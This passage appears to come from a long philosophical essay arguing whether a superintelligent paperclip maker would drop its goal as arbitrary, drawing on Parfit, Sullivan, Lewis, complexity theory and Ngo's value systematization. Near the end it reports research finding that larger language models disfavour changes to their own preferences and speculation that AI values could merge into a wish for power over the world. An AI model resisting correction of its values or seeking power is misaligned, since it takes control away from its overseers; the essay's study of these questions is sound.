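The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2013) made a related criticism of Yudkowsky, who treats morality as something like logic. Logic needs axioms, and the blog argues that human nature provides morality's, because morality makes sense only for beings with certain goals and needs. Yudkowsky would deny that human nature is what makes an action right. But it is harder to explain how he came to mean his own standard by "right", rather than the pebble-sorters' standard, without appealing to the fact that he is human.

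Yvain seems to be right that Yudkowsky's choice of words doesn't settle much. Yudkowsky's view resembles relativism because it offers no neutral way to decide between a human and a pebble-sorter. It differs from the usual kind because it lets a human say, without qualification, that caring about people is better than caring about pebbles. But whether we call the view relativist makes no difference to the argument from arbitrariness. Yudkowsky and these critics can agree that a pebble-sorter who knew everything about human morality might go on sorting. A moral realist may reply that the standard isn't merely human and also applies to pebble-sorters and machines. That objection is different from saying that humans find paperclips pointless, and it needs its own defence.

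Roko had another reason for thinking that the two sides really disagree. Suppose humans and pebble-sorters went to war over the galaxy. You couldn't end the war by telling them that humans do what they ought to do and pebble-sorters do what they p-ought to do, because they would still want different things done with the same galaxy.

Yudkowsky answered that a conflict doesn't require a disagreement. Game theory, the mathematical study of how agents act when each one's results depend on what the others do, regularly models agents with different goals without assuming that one of them has a false belief. He asked whether humans disagree with natural selection, and if so, how they would persuade it. People who use contraception are working against natural selection, but it has no mind to persuade.

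Agents with different goals can also make deals. A later commenter pointed out that a paperclip maker and a staple maker could both gain by building one machine that served both goals, if otherwise neither would get anything. The deal would change how each agent acted, but each would keep its original goal.

### Goals that every agent needs

Roko also suggested that some goals might break the symmetry because an agent has to pursue them first, whatever else it wants. Energy and knowledge are plausible examples. Humans, pebble-sorters and paperclip makers all need both, so nobody could dismiss them as the taste of one species. If goals like these were the only ones that weren't arbitrary, a paperclip maker that reflected on its goals might decide to pursue energy and knowledge for their own sake.

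One reply in the discussion was that these goals aren't universal. The means an agent needs depend on its circumstances, such as whether it has powerful rivals. Some final goals also make the usual means useless or harmful. For example, an agent that wanted above all to own nothing would have no use for a power station.

The other reply was that being useful for everything doesn't make something worth wanting for itself. Anyone who thinks it does is relying on a standard, and another mind could hold the opposite one. This reply is stronger because it would hold even if every agent did need the same things. The paperclip maker already wants energy and knowledge because they help it make paperclips. If it gave up paperclips to concentrate on energy, it would lose its reason for wanting energy.

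### What a parable can establish

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated by lengthy parables and analogies, where a reader would expect plenty of evidence. They have a commercial interest, since critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. But the complaint is partly fair, because we can't learn from a story about birds what goals any real machine will have.

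But some uses of the story don't require evidence about real machines. The third premise is a claim about every agent that sees its goal as arbitrary, so one possible exception refutes it. The parables describe an agent that understands human standards perfectly but isn't motivated by them, and the description doesn't seem contradictory. Someone who thinks no such mind could exist needs to explain what would prevent it.

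The book also uses the birds to support a prediction, and here the critics have a better case. In the *iabied misc discussion thread*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, one reader quotes the passage that follows the parable. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that most alien species probably wouldn't choose to have a large prime number of stones in all their homes, because there are so many other things to want. They say this is as easy to predict as your next lottery ticket losing. In the same way, they write, most powerful AIs created by anything like current methods wouldn't choose to build a future full of happy, free people.

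The reader objects that this conclusion is too strong. If only a few of the very many possible goals are good, builders may well miss the ones they are aiming for, but it doesn't follow that they will. Another participant adds that the argument seems to treat every possible mind as equally likely, which is unrealistic for machines that people design. Almost none of the possible computer programs play chess, but programmers who set out to write a chess program usually succeed.

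Yudkowsky and Soares separately justify their pessimism by arguing that present training methods tend to produce complex, strange preferences that nobody intended. The nest parable can't show whether this claim about training is true.

If builders can reliably give a machine the goals they choose, they could build one that cares whether humans find its goals pointless. Such a machine might well stop making paperclips once it understood what people thought of that goal. It would stop because its builders had made it care, and a more intelligent machine without that concern would go on making paperclips.

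## Goals that draw lines without a relevant difference

Learning that humans find paperclips pointless gives the paperclip maker no motive to stop making them. But a goal can also be called arbitrary because it treats two things differently when there is no relevant difference between them, and this complaint doesn't rely on human tastes. We would criticise a teacher who gave different marks to two identical essays, whatever her own tastes were. If making such distinctions is a mistake in reasoning, we might expect a superintelligence, which reasons better than we do, to find the mistake in its own goal and correct it.

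### Future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known examples of preferences with this fault. In one, a man cares a great deal, and equally, about how pleasant or painful every part of his future will be, except future Tuesdays, which don't matter to him at all. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man would rather be in agony next Tuesday than in mild pain next Wednesday, but when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

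Parfit's imagined man knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt far more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He doesn't see the pain as a penance or as a way to toughen himself. He prefers the agony simply because it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is no reason, and writes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

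Parfit was arguing against followers of David Hume, who think that a desire can be criticized as irrational only if it involves a mistaken belief. The man has no false beliefs, so if his preference is irrational, Hume's followers are wrong. Parfit doesn't think every odd desire is irrational. Many people hate the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks, and he sees nothing irrational in that. He also defends Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because they like the idea, calling this desire "an excellent whim".

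Parfit offers a more familiar case for anyone who thinks the man is too bizarre to teach us anything. Many people care less about a pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines someone who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This person would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Parfit thinks it may be defensible to care gradually less about more distant pain, but he finds it hard to believe that a pain 53 weeks away could matter only half as much as one 52 weeks away.

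Another of Parfit's examples, Within-a-Mile-Altruism, has the same kind of cutoff. A man gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home, but won't help those who live a mile and a quarter away. A charity might adopt such a rule to limit its spending, but this man actually cares much less about people beyond the line. Parfit objects to the line at one mile, not to caring more about one's own community. He even allows that someone who cares about nobody but himself may not be irrational, though such a person would be deplorable.

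In these cases, Parfit says, the person's concern depends on a property that is "purely positional" and "draws an arbitrary line". A blog post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), says the preference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike. But a preference isn't irrational just because it ignores the intrinsic features of things. As the philosopher Abelard Podgorski points out in *Rationality and Time Bias* (2024), it doesn't seem irrational to care more about your child's pain than about a stranger's, even though whose pain it is isn't an intrinsic feature of the pain. So Parfit's complaint depends on the line being arbitrary, and we need to know what makes it arbitrary.

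### Unstable or arbitrary

Parfit's man is odd in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose that on Monday he has to choose between 100 units of pain on Tuesday and 1 unit on Wednesday. He gives Tuesday's pain no weight, so he chooses Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he gives the pain its full weight and wants to undo the choice. If the surgeon offered to postpone the operation until Wednesday with an extra 20 units of pain, the man would accept. He would then suffer 21 units, when on Monday he could have chosen 1.

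A second man is like the first, except that he never minds pain on Tuesdays, even while he is feeling it. The table shows how much weight each man gives to the two options.

| | 100 units on Tuesday | 1 unit on Wednesday | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's man, on Monday | 0 | 1 | Tuesday |
| Parfit's man, on Tuesday | 100 | 1 | Wednesday |
| The altered man, on Monday | 0 | 1 | Tuesday |
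| The altered man, on Tuesday | 0 | 1 | Tuesday |

The altered man never changes his mind, so the surgeon can't charge him for changing it. But he still prefers 100 units of pain to 1 because of the day of the week. His preference is now stable but remains arbitrary, so instability and arbitrariness are different faults.

Podgorski makes the same separation with a character called Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. He feels the same way about past pain, so when he learns of an accident that hurt him as a child, he is glad it happened on a Tuesday. His preference doesn't depend on what day it is now, so it doesn't reverse as the week goes by.

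Ordinary impatience can also have one fault without the other. Preston Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, describes someone who prefers one cookie now to two tomorrow, but prefers two cookies in eight days to one in seven. A week later, she will want the single cookie instead. Economists usually object to this reversal, but not to impatience at a constant rate. Suppose each day's delay multiplies a cookie's value by 0.4. Two cookies tomorrow are worth 0.8 of a cookie now, so someone this impatient takes the single cookie. Another week's delay shrinks both options by the same factor, so she never reverses her choice. Greene thinks she is irrational anyway, because she ends up with less pleasure merely to have it sooner.

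A reflecting agent would have a motive to stop the reversals, because they keep it from getting something it wants. Parfit's man can foresee on Monday that he will rebel on Tuesday. He could prevent this by coming to care about future Tuesdays, or by ceasing to mind Tuesday pain when it arrives. Given his Monday preferences, he would do better to stop minding, because he could then keep moving his pains to Tuesdays without losing anything he cares about. So an intelligent agent in his position might well turn itself into the altered man, which would make it stable without removing the arbitrary line.

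### The non-arbitrariness principle

In her 2018 book *Time Biases*, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan turns the complaint into a general principle, which she calls Non-Arbitrariness: "At any given time, a prudentially rational agent's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences." As Campbell (2019) explains in a review of the book, Sullivan counts a difference between two things as arbitrary if it provides no prudential reason to prefer one to the other, meaning no reason that concerns the agent's own good. Greene and Sullivan (2015) had already argued in *Against Time Bias* that anyone who thinks it irrational to prefer pleasures sooner should also think it irrational to prefer pains to be in the past.

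According to Timmerman (2020) in *Review of Time Biases*, Sullivan combines the principle with two premises to argue that impatient people's preferences are irrational. The premises are that distance from the present is an arbitrary difference between events and that these preferences are sensitive to it. Smartt (2021) notes in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting* that, on Sullivan's account, a preference can also go wrong by giving a relevant feature too much weight. For example, waiting for a doughnut may be unpleasant, but someone can overestimate how unpleasant it will be.

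In an earlier statement of the view, in *Featured Philosop-her*, Sullivan (2014) writes that discounting past experiences would be irrational if it were arbitrary and also reduced a person's overall well-being. Latham and colleagues, in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, treat these two criticisms separately and call arguments that a preference can make people worse off "upshot arguments". Both criticisms apply to Parfit's man, who draws an odd line and suffers terribly because of it, and this may explain why he seems so clearly irrational. It also makes him an unreliable guide to cases in which an arbitrary line doesn't harm the person who draws it.

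The word "prudentially" limits Sullivan's principle to preferences about the agent's own good. The principle therefore doesn't cover the within-a-mile altruist, whose own life may go very well, or a paperclip maker that has no welfare. Podgorski considers a broader version without that word, which would apply to any rational agent's preferences. The argument from arbitrariness needs this broader version, and Podgorski shows that many common views conflict with it.

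On Hume's view, there are no reasons for or against our most basic preferences. If so, every basic preference depends on differences that are arbitrary in Sullivan's sense, and her principle would rule them all out. Hume's followers reject the principle instead, and they can still criticise preferences that conflict with one another. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples is inconsistent, but there is no inconsistency in preferring apples to oranges for no reason. Sullivan calls her principle an "elementary requirement of consistency and coherence", but Podgorski seems right to say that it is a demand for justification, since Garfield's preferences are consistent with one another.

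Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson allow that there can be reasons for preferences but think that some grounds for a preference are neutral, so that nothing counts for or against them. A preference based on a neutral ground is permissible by default. They count other grounds as bad, as when someone prefers a cheap fish and chip shop because it offers a higher chance of food poisoning. On this view, caring about Tuesdays might be harmless if nothing else were at stake. But Parfit's man accepts 99 extra units of pain, which is a reason against his choice even if the day is neutral.

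Other philosophers think that desires create reasons. If people are better off when they get what they want, then Garfield is in one way better off having his pain on a Tuesday, which gives him a reason to prefer it. This looks circular, because he can't have first formed the preference for a reason that the preference itself creates. Podgorski replies that Garfield might start with an arbitrary preference and later keep it for the satisfaction it brings. Parfit came to reject desire-based reasons altogether, but people who accept them can't easily fault Garfield for his preference.

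Craig Callender objects, more practically, that real people never care about time purely for its own sake. They also think about ageing, uncertainty and death, so a principle against pure preferences about time would apply only to imaginary people. Greene answers that a bad reason doesn't become a good one when someone has other reasons too. The chance of food poisoning is still no reason to choose a fish and chip shop, even if its food is also cheaper. Callender's objection would be weaker still when applied to an artificial agent whose designers had written a preference for a date or place directly into its utility function.

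### Street's coherent eccentric

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street defends people with strange but coherent values. She argues that an eccentric who knows all the facts, and whose values fit together, makes no mistake by his own standards. If we still feel that he must be irrational, she says, we have imagined him badly. A critical blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes how she reaches this conclusion.

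People who picture Parfit's man usually imagine someone who regrets his choice when Tuesday comes. Street points out that such a man works against himself. On other days he arranges for the pain to fall on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and our unease may be about how he treats that person.

Street therefore describes a man called Indy, who is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes. Perhaps a strange evolutionary history gave him a weekly psychological cycle. On Tuesdays he notices pain but feels detached from it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Once we imagine this in detail, it no longer seems obviously irrational for him to have his operation on a Tuesday.

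The post objects that Indy may not care about Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him, so his preference could reflect a difference in how the pain feels. To remove that difference, the post describes a case in which Indy must choose between two sessions in a machine that controls his experiences. On Tuesday the machine would make him suffer intensely, while convincing him that it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself. On Wednesday it would make him suffer only moderately. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, his preference seems as irrational as ever.

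This is a good objection to defending Indy on the ground that he doesn't really suffer. But Street could accept that a coherent Indy would choose Tuesday. He knows what the machine will do to him, and nothing else he wants counts against the choice. While the machine is running he would beg for it to stop, but only because it has given him a false belief about the date. Calling him irrational then depends on our intuition that the date can't matter, which Street is questioning.

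A moral realist would answer that Indy has a reason to avoid intense suffering on every day of the week, whatever he prefers. On this view, Indy's preferences are mistaken even if they are consistent, just as a conspiracy theorist's beliefs can be consistent and nearly all false. He couldn't discover the mistake by checking his preferences against one another. Street's defenders will reply that beliefs can be false because there is a world for them to match, and that the realist still has to show that preferences have something similar to match.

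Realists can also argue that we can't define coherence without deciding which differences matter. Smartt discusses an example from John Broome, in which Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, and climbing to staying at home. These preferences seem circular, but Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home after turning down a climbing trip, so he counts that as a different option from staying at home when nobody has offered him one. If people could always divide their options like this, nobody's preferences would be circular, and the rule against circular preferences would exclude nothing. Broome concludes that some differences are too slight to justify a preference.

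If he is right, Street's eccentric must accept some limits on which lines to draw in order to be coherent. But Smartt describes a reply by Jamie Dreier, who thinks there is a fact about which options an agent really distinguishes. On this view, an agent that merely invents a distinction to escape criticism still has circular preferences. This keeps the rule from being empty without anyone having to decide which differences ought to matter. It also leaves Indy coherent, because he really distinguishes Tuesdays from other days.

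### Paperclips within a mile

Suppose engineers build a machine whose final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible within a mile of their factory's flagpole. A paperclip adds one to the machine's utility if it is an inch inside the line, but nothing if it is an inch outside. The machine might still bring in steel from other continents to make paperclips near the flagpole. It ranks outcomes the same way every day, so it is as stable as Garfield.

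A paperclip maker that values paperclips differently depending on where they are seems to have a more arbitrary goal than an ordinary paperclip maker. Two paperclips from the same box may differ only in where they are, whereas a paperclip and a staple have different shapes. Staples also hold paper together, but that similarity matters only to someone who wants to hold paper together. So Parfit's diagnosis, which is about positions, doesn't obviously apply to the ordinary paperclip maker.

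The edge of what counts as a paperclip could still be a sharp line. In a long row of wires, each bent slightly less than the last, the utility might suddenly drop from one to zero, like the drop in concern after 52 weeks. But the machine could remove the sharp line by giving partial credit to borderline cases, and its goal would still be to fill the universe with paperclips.

If the engineers' goal were instrumental, its purpose would determine whether distance is relevant. They might want paperclips near the flagpole because their clerks have to fetch them on foot. A paperclip just over a mile away would then be almost as useful as one just under a mile away, and a machine that shared their purpose would have a good reason to replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. A final goal has no further purpose that could determine what is relevant. Distance matters a great deal under the machine's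 own utility function but not at all by the standard most humans would apply, and the machine can know this without caring. A realist may say that stance-independent reasons determine whether distance is relevant, but then the criticism depends on there being such reasons.

People who accept the non-arbitrariness principle disagree about which differences are arbitrary. Suppose you wake up in hospital with no memory of the past few days, and learn that either you had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or you will have one hour of it tomorrow. Most people hope they had the ten hours yesterday. Sullivan thinks the difference between past and future is arbitrary, so you ought to hope for the shorter operation. Many other philosophers reject impatience as arbitrary but think a real difference between past and future justifies hoping the surgery is over. Campbell points out that Sullivan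 also holds that a rational agent wants her life from now on to go as well as possible, and that this principle supports hoping for the ten hours.

More information about an agent's preferences doesn't settle such disputes. Latham and colleagues describe arguments that start from an observed pattern, such as earlier findings that people care more about whether an unpleasant event is past or future than about whether a pleasant one is. To conclude that these preferences are arbitrary, we also need the premise that an event's pleasantness is irrelevant to how much its timing should matter, and we can't establish that premise by experiment. A superintelligence could measure its own preferences far more precisely, but it would still need a similar premise.

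The flagpole machine's goal is arbitrary by a standard on which distance is irrelevant, and the machine can easily see this, so the first two premises of the argument from arbitrariness hold. But the third premise requires that the machine be moved by the standard, as it might be if it already accepted a rule against drawing lines without a relevant difference.

Even then, the rule wouldn't determine what the machine should want instead. The within-a-mile altruist could remove his line by helping people everywhere or by no longer helping his neighbours, and Parfit allows that someone with no concern for others may not be irrational. The flagpole machine could likewise treat all paperclips alike by valuing none of them or by valuing them everywhere. If it valued them everywhere, it would be the original paperclip maker.

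## Arbitrariness as complexity

Dropping the one-mile limit from the flagpole machine's goal would remove an arbitrary line and also make the goal shorter to state. Some people who call a goal arbitrary are objecting to its length. Suppose a machine's goal were to make paperclips on weekdays, staples at weekends and thimbles in leap years. This goal sounds patched together, and we want to know the reason for each part, whereas "make paperclips" has no separate parts to explain.

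The two complaints often overlap. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays takes more words to describe than a man who minds pain every day, though Parfit objects to the distinction between Tuesdays and other days, not to the extra words. But length seems easier to judge fairly, because we can count the words in a description without asking what anyone likes. Complexity therefore looks like a flaw that a superintelligence could find in its own goal, whatever that goal was.

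### The shortest program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently worked out how to measure complexity by the length of computer programs. We can apply their idea to a goal by treating it as a utility function. A program computes the goal if it takes a description of any outcome and returns that outcome's utility. The descriptive complexity of a goal G, written K(G), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes G on a chosen machine. The machine has to be a general-purpose computer, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

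Only the shortest program counts. If someone writes a million lines of code that only count paperclips, K is still small, because a much shorter program would do the same job. If coin tosses decide how much each of a million shapes of bent wire is worth, the resulting goal has a large K, because almost certainly no program for it would be much shorter than the list of scores.

No program can calculate K for every goal. A superintelligence can prove that its goal is simple by finding a short program for it, since K is no larger than that program's length. But it generally can't prove that its goal is complicated, because it would have to show that no short program exists. This makes the second premise of the argument from arbitrariness, that the machine will see that its goal is arbitrary, a little shaky here.

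### Paperclips until 2100

The larger problem is the choice of language. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. We can define a goal in the same way. If a "clipple" is a paperclip made before 2100 or a staple made later, a machine whose goal is to make clipples will make paperclips until 2100 and staples afterwards.

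The goal "make paperclips until 2100 and staples after that" is longer in English than "make paperclips", and it seems more arbitrary. But imagine a language with no words for paperclips or staples. It has the word "clipple" for a paperclip made before 2100 or a staple made later, and "staplip" for a staple made before 2100 or a paperclip made later. Its speakers would have to define a paperclip as a clipple made before 2100 or a staplip made later, and they might wonder why anyone would want a thing that changes so abruptly in 2100.

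Suppose that in both languages a noun costs 10 bits and the clause about the date costs 25.

| Goal | Length in English | Length in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 bits | 45 bits |
| Paperclips until 2100, staples afterwards | 45 bits | 10 bits |

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every goal G,

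|K_U(G) − K_V(G)| ≤ c.

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on the goal. A V program can run on U with a translator in front of it. The translator has a fixed length, so a goal is at most that much longer on U than on V, and the same holds in the other direction. In the example, the translator consists of two 45-bit definitions, one for each unfamiliar noun, so c is 90 bits.

The coin-toss goal needs about a million bits in either language, so a difference of 90 bits won't make it shorter than the goal of making paperclips. But a change of language can lengthen one goal by c and shorten another by c, so the gap between them can change by as much as 2c. The gap between the two goals compared earlier was only 35 bits, and the change of language reversed it. Even the result for the coin-toss goal depends on fixing the two languages first, because someone could design a third language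 with a short word for that whole list of scores. The constant linking that language to English would be about a million bits.

The philosopher David Lewis met the same problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) while trying to say what a law of nature is. He thought the laws were the regularities in the true theory that best combines simplicity with information. But any theory can be made to look simple. If a predicate F applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds, and F is treated as a basic word, then the whole theory can be stated as "everything is F". Lewis therefore allowed only basic words that name perfectly natural properties, such as having a certain electric charge. On this view, the right language to use depends on which properties are perfectly natural. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes a related measure, on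 which a property is more natural the shorter its definition in perfectly natural terms.

If Lewis is right that some properties are more natural than others, clipples really are more complicated than paperclips, because their definition includes everything in the definition of a paperclip and more. Someone who rejects natural properties can say only that clipples are more complicated in the languages people happen to speak.

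### Which goals are complicated

Complexity is a poor reason to call a paperclip goal arbitrary, since human values seem more complex. A program that counts paperclips needs a definition of a paperclip and an instruction to add. The definition would be longer than it sounds, since it would have to deal with plastic clips, hairpins and half-bent wires. But a program that ranked outcomes as people do would seem to need definitions of friendship, fairness, pain, privacy and much else, and a way to weigh them against one another. Early writers on AI safety stressed how vast and unspoken human values are, as Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) recall in *Utility Engineering*. In a classic example, an AI told to make dinner finds nothing in the fridge and cooks the family cat, because nobody had thought to mention that the family cared about the cat too.

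Nobody has written either program, so the comparison is a guess. Human values might have a short description, such as "as much pleasure as possible", though most people would reject that one once they saw it favoured filling the universe with whatever small arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently. If human values are as complicated as they look, anyone who says a superintelligence would drop a complicated goal should expect it to drop human welfare before paperclips.

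A goal's complexity is also a poor guide to whether it is pointless. The goal of covering Mars with copies of one particular telephone directory is very complex, because a machine with that goal would need a program that contained the directory. But that machine would be no better or worse for us than one with the goal of covering Mars with paperclips.

The difference in complexity between paperclips and human values may be smaller for a superintelligence than for a programmer starting from nothing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, argues that we should judge how simple a value is relative to the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. This relative complexity can be written as K(G | W), the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal G given the agent's world-model W. A superintelligence that had studied people would already have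 a concept of human flourishing and could refer to it in a few bits, so neither goal might be very complicated relative to its world-model.

### Simple hypotheses and simple goals

People may regard complexity as a flaw because in science it often is one. Every emerald examined so far is green and, if the date in Goodman's definition of "grue" is still to come, also grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the hypotheses disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. Nearly everyone expects those to be green too.

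One way to justify this expectation is to give simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability, meaning their probability before any evidence comes in. Solomonoff's scheme gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. With the lengths in the table, a 10-bit hypothesis starts out 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) times as probable as a 45-bit one.

One good reason to favour simplicity in this way is that probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and there are far more long hypotheses than short ones, so most of the long ones must have tiny probabilities. Another is that anyone can patch a hypothesis to fit past observations, but such patches tend to fail on new ones.

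Neither reason applies to goals. Goals don't divide up a fixed total, and a goal implies no predictions that could fail. On 1 January 2100, the clipple maker will switch its factories to staples. Someone who had believed that all emeralds were grue would discover their mistake on that date, but nothing the clipple maker observes then could show that it had wanted the wrong thing.

The preference for simple hypotheses helps us find out what is true. To extend it to goals, we would need some truth about what is worth wanting, independent of what the agent wants, and a reason to think that this truth is simple. We would need both even if wanting something is much like believing it would be good, so that likeness alone doesn't show that whatever counts against a patched belief counts against a patched goal too.

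### Guessing what a machine wants

A claim about which goal a machine has is a belief, so simplicity can count in its favour. Suppose a machine has made only paperclips for years. Its behaviour fits both the hypothesis that it wants paperclips and the hypothesis that it wants clipples, and an observer has to decide between them.

Lewis argued that behaviour alone could never settle such questions. To interpret a person, we assign a probability and a value to each possible world. If the person has the same evidence and does the same things in two of these worlds, we can swap the numbers we gave them, and our interpretation will still fit everything the person does. With enough swaps, we can turn a sensible interpretation of a kind person into one in which she longs for horrible things to happen where she can't see them.

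So interpreters need a further rule, and Lewis thought they should presume that people have reasonable desires, and desires for fairly natural things. For example, we should take someone to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants one lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis meant that what a mental state is about depends partly on which candidates are more natural, not that people happen to avoid strange desires or that strange desires are bad.

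Evidence can override the presumption. Lewis discusses "quaddition", which is like addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 when a number is too large. A pupil who sees a plus sign intends to add, even if nothing in her head rules out quadding. But if she decides to quadd, interpreters should say that she intends to quadd. Similarly, we should presume that a machine with a history of making paperclips wants paperclips. But if we find code in it that switches it to making staples in 2100, we should say that it wants clipples.

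Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, doubts that naturalness explains much of why some desires seem bizarre. When Mary orders mushroom soup, we could explain her order by supposing that she wants a saucer of mud and thinks the waiter will bring one. We reject this explanation even though a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. Schwarz argues that we do so because we presume that other people want roughly what we want. If that is right, a desire seems bizarre largely because it is far from human desires. Presuming human-like desires is sensible with Mary, but not with a machine that engineers built to want something else.

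Even if naturalness matters as much as Lewis thought, observers can use his rule only to decide which goal to ascribe to a machine. The rule gives the machine no reason to change the goal it has. For example, a clipple maker could learn from the rule that others might misunderstand its goal until 2100, but not that it should pursue a different goal.

### The cost of a long goal

A machine might still have practical reasons to simplify its goal, because storing the goal and consulting it when making decisions both take resources. Unless the goal is one of the planet-sized ones that Armstrong excluded, storing it takes few resources, especially for a machine that must already store enough knowledge to run an economy.

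Simpler goals don't always save computation either. A utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever produces the most welfare, has a fairly short principle but may need a very long calculation to apply it. Ngo points out that the utilitarian can do the calculation once and then rely on rules of thumb. He adds that patchwork values can also be slow to apply, because people who live by many separate rules must stop and think whenever two conflict. His example is religious scholars who endlessly debate how an ancient rule applies to modern life.

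When a machine simplifies its goal to save resources, it judges the savings by the goal it already has. The machine that values coin-toss shapes might replace its million scores with a rough formula if this freed enough memory to get it more of the shapes it values. It wouldn't need to think that having a long goal was bad. A machine with a separate preference for simple goals would also judge the goal itself by how simple it was.

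### Pressure to simplify

Training could also simplify a machine's values without the machine judging them to be too complicated. In one such process, which Ngo calls value systematization, an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader value, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's theory. Simplicity competes with conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping what the agent already cares about, just as it competes with fitting the data in science.

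Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about welfare. They must then accept conclusions that most people find repugnant, so he thinks the view attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He also notes that people rarely try to systematize their tastes in food. One reader of the essay replied that even in morality, the urge to systematize may be found mainly among modern, educated Westerners, who learned the habit from science and then applied it to their values.

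Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, may have a similar tendency. Developers train a network by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers, a process known to favour simple solutions. Ngo points to "grokking", in which a network that has stopped improving on its training examples becomes much better at new ones if training continues. He expects advanced AIs to start with a mixture of values that earned them rewards in training. If these included curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources, simplification might merge them into a wish for power over the world. It might instead merge values such as human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence, and Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict which would happen.

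Some people expect pressure to simplify goals to lead a machine very far from what people want. They argue that a more intelligent mind stores what it knows in a more compressed form, and that its goals will be compressed as well. The simplest goals, on this argument, score each of many small things separately and add up the scores. They also apply everywhere, because a limit such as "in this room" raises questions about what counts as a room. A machine with such a goal would fill the universe with copies of some tiny pattern. Yudkowsky calls these patterns "molecular squiggles", and now prefers them to paperclips as an example. If this argument is right, a paperclip maker under pressure to simplify might well give up paperclips, but only for something even further from what people want.

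The argument moves too quickly from compressing the description of a goal to changing the goal. Suppose a simple machine has the goal of picking 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the whole numbers up to 10. When it learns about even numbers, it can store this goal in fewer bits, but it will still pick the same numbers. Learning can change a goal when the goal stops making sense. A sailor who wants to reach the edge of the Earth needs a new goal once he learns that the Earth is round, perhaps reaching the South Pole or space. But a better theory of the world would probably still include paperclips, unlike the edge of the Earth.

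Ngo himself has two doubts about squiggles. First, an AI's earlier values would count against such an alien goal, and he expects advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data and so need to simplify more. Second, a superintelligence would still think in terms of large things as well as molecules, so "maximise power" might be about as simple for it as a squiggle, and "maximise human flourishing" perhaps only a little more complex.

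### Tests on trained models

Researchers have begun to test whether the values of trained models become more orderly as the models grow. Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked 23 large language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. Larger models contradicted themselves less, and the largest had circular preferences among three sampled states less than 1% of the time. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

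Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This looks like Ngo's conservatism, although the researchers say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a harder test. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 set-ups, models passed this test only about 60% of the time on average, even though they nearly always picked the better of two versions when shown both together.

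Larger models didn't reliably do better. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the smallest model passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%. The test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure, and most of the models' choices moved in the right direction overall. Ajavi and colleagues warn that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

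Both studies measure coherence, and a coherent goal can be arbitrarily complicated. A machine that wanted clipples would never have circular preferences, and neither would one that ranked bent wires by its million coin-toss scores. In the earlier study, Mazeika and colleagues do report one result about short descriptions. They found that the value a model places on N units of something often closely follows the formula a ln(N) + b, so two numbers describe its preferences over any quantity of that thing. Using such curves, they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

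## Arbitrary because nothing supports the goal

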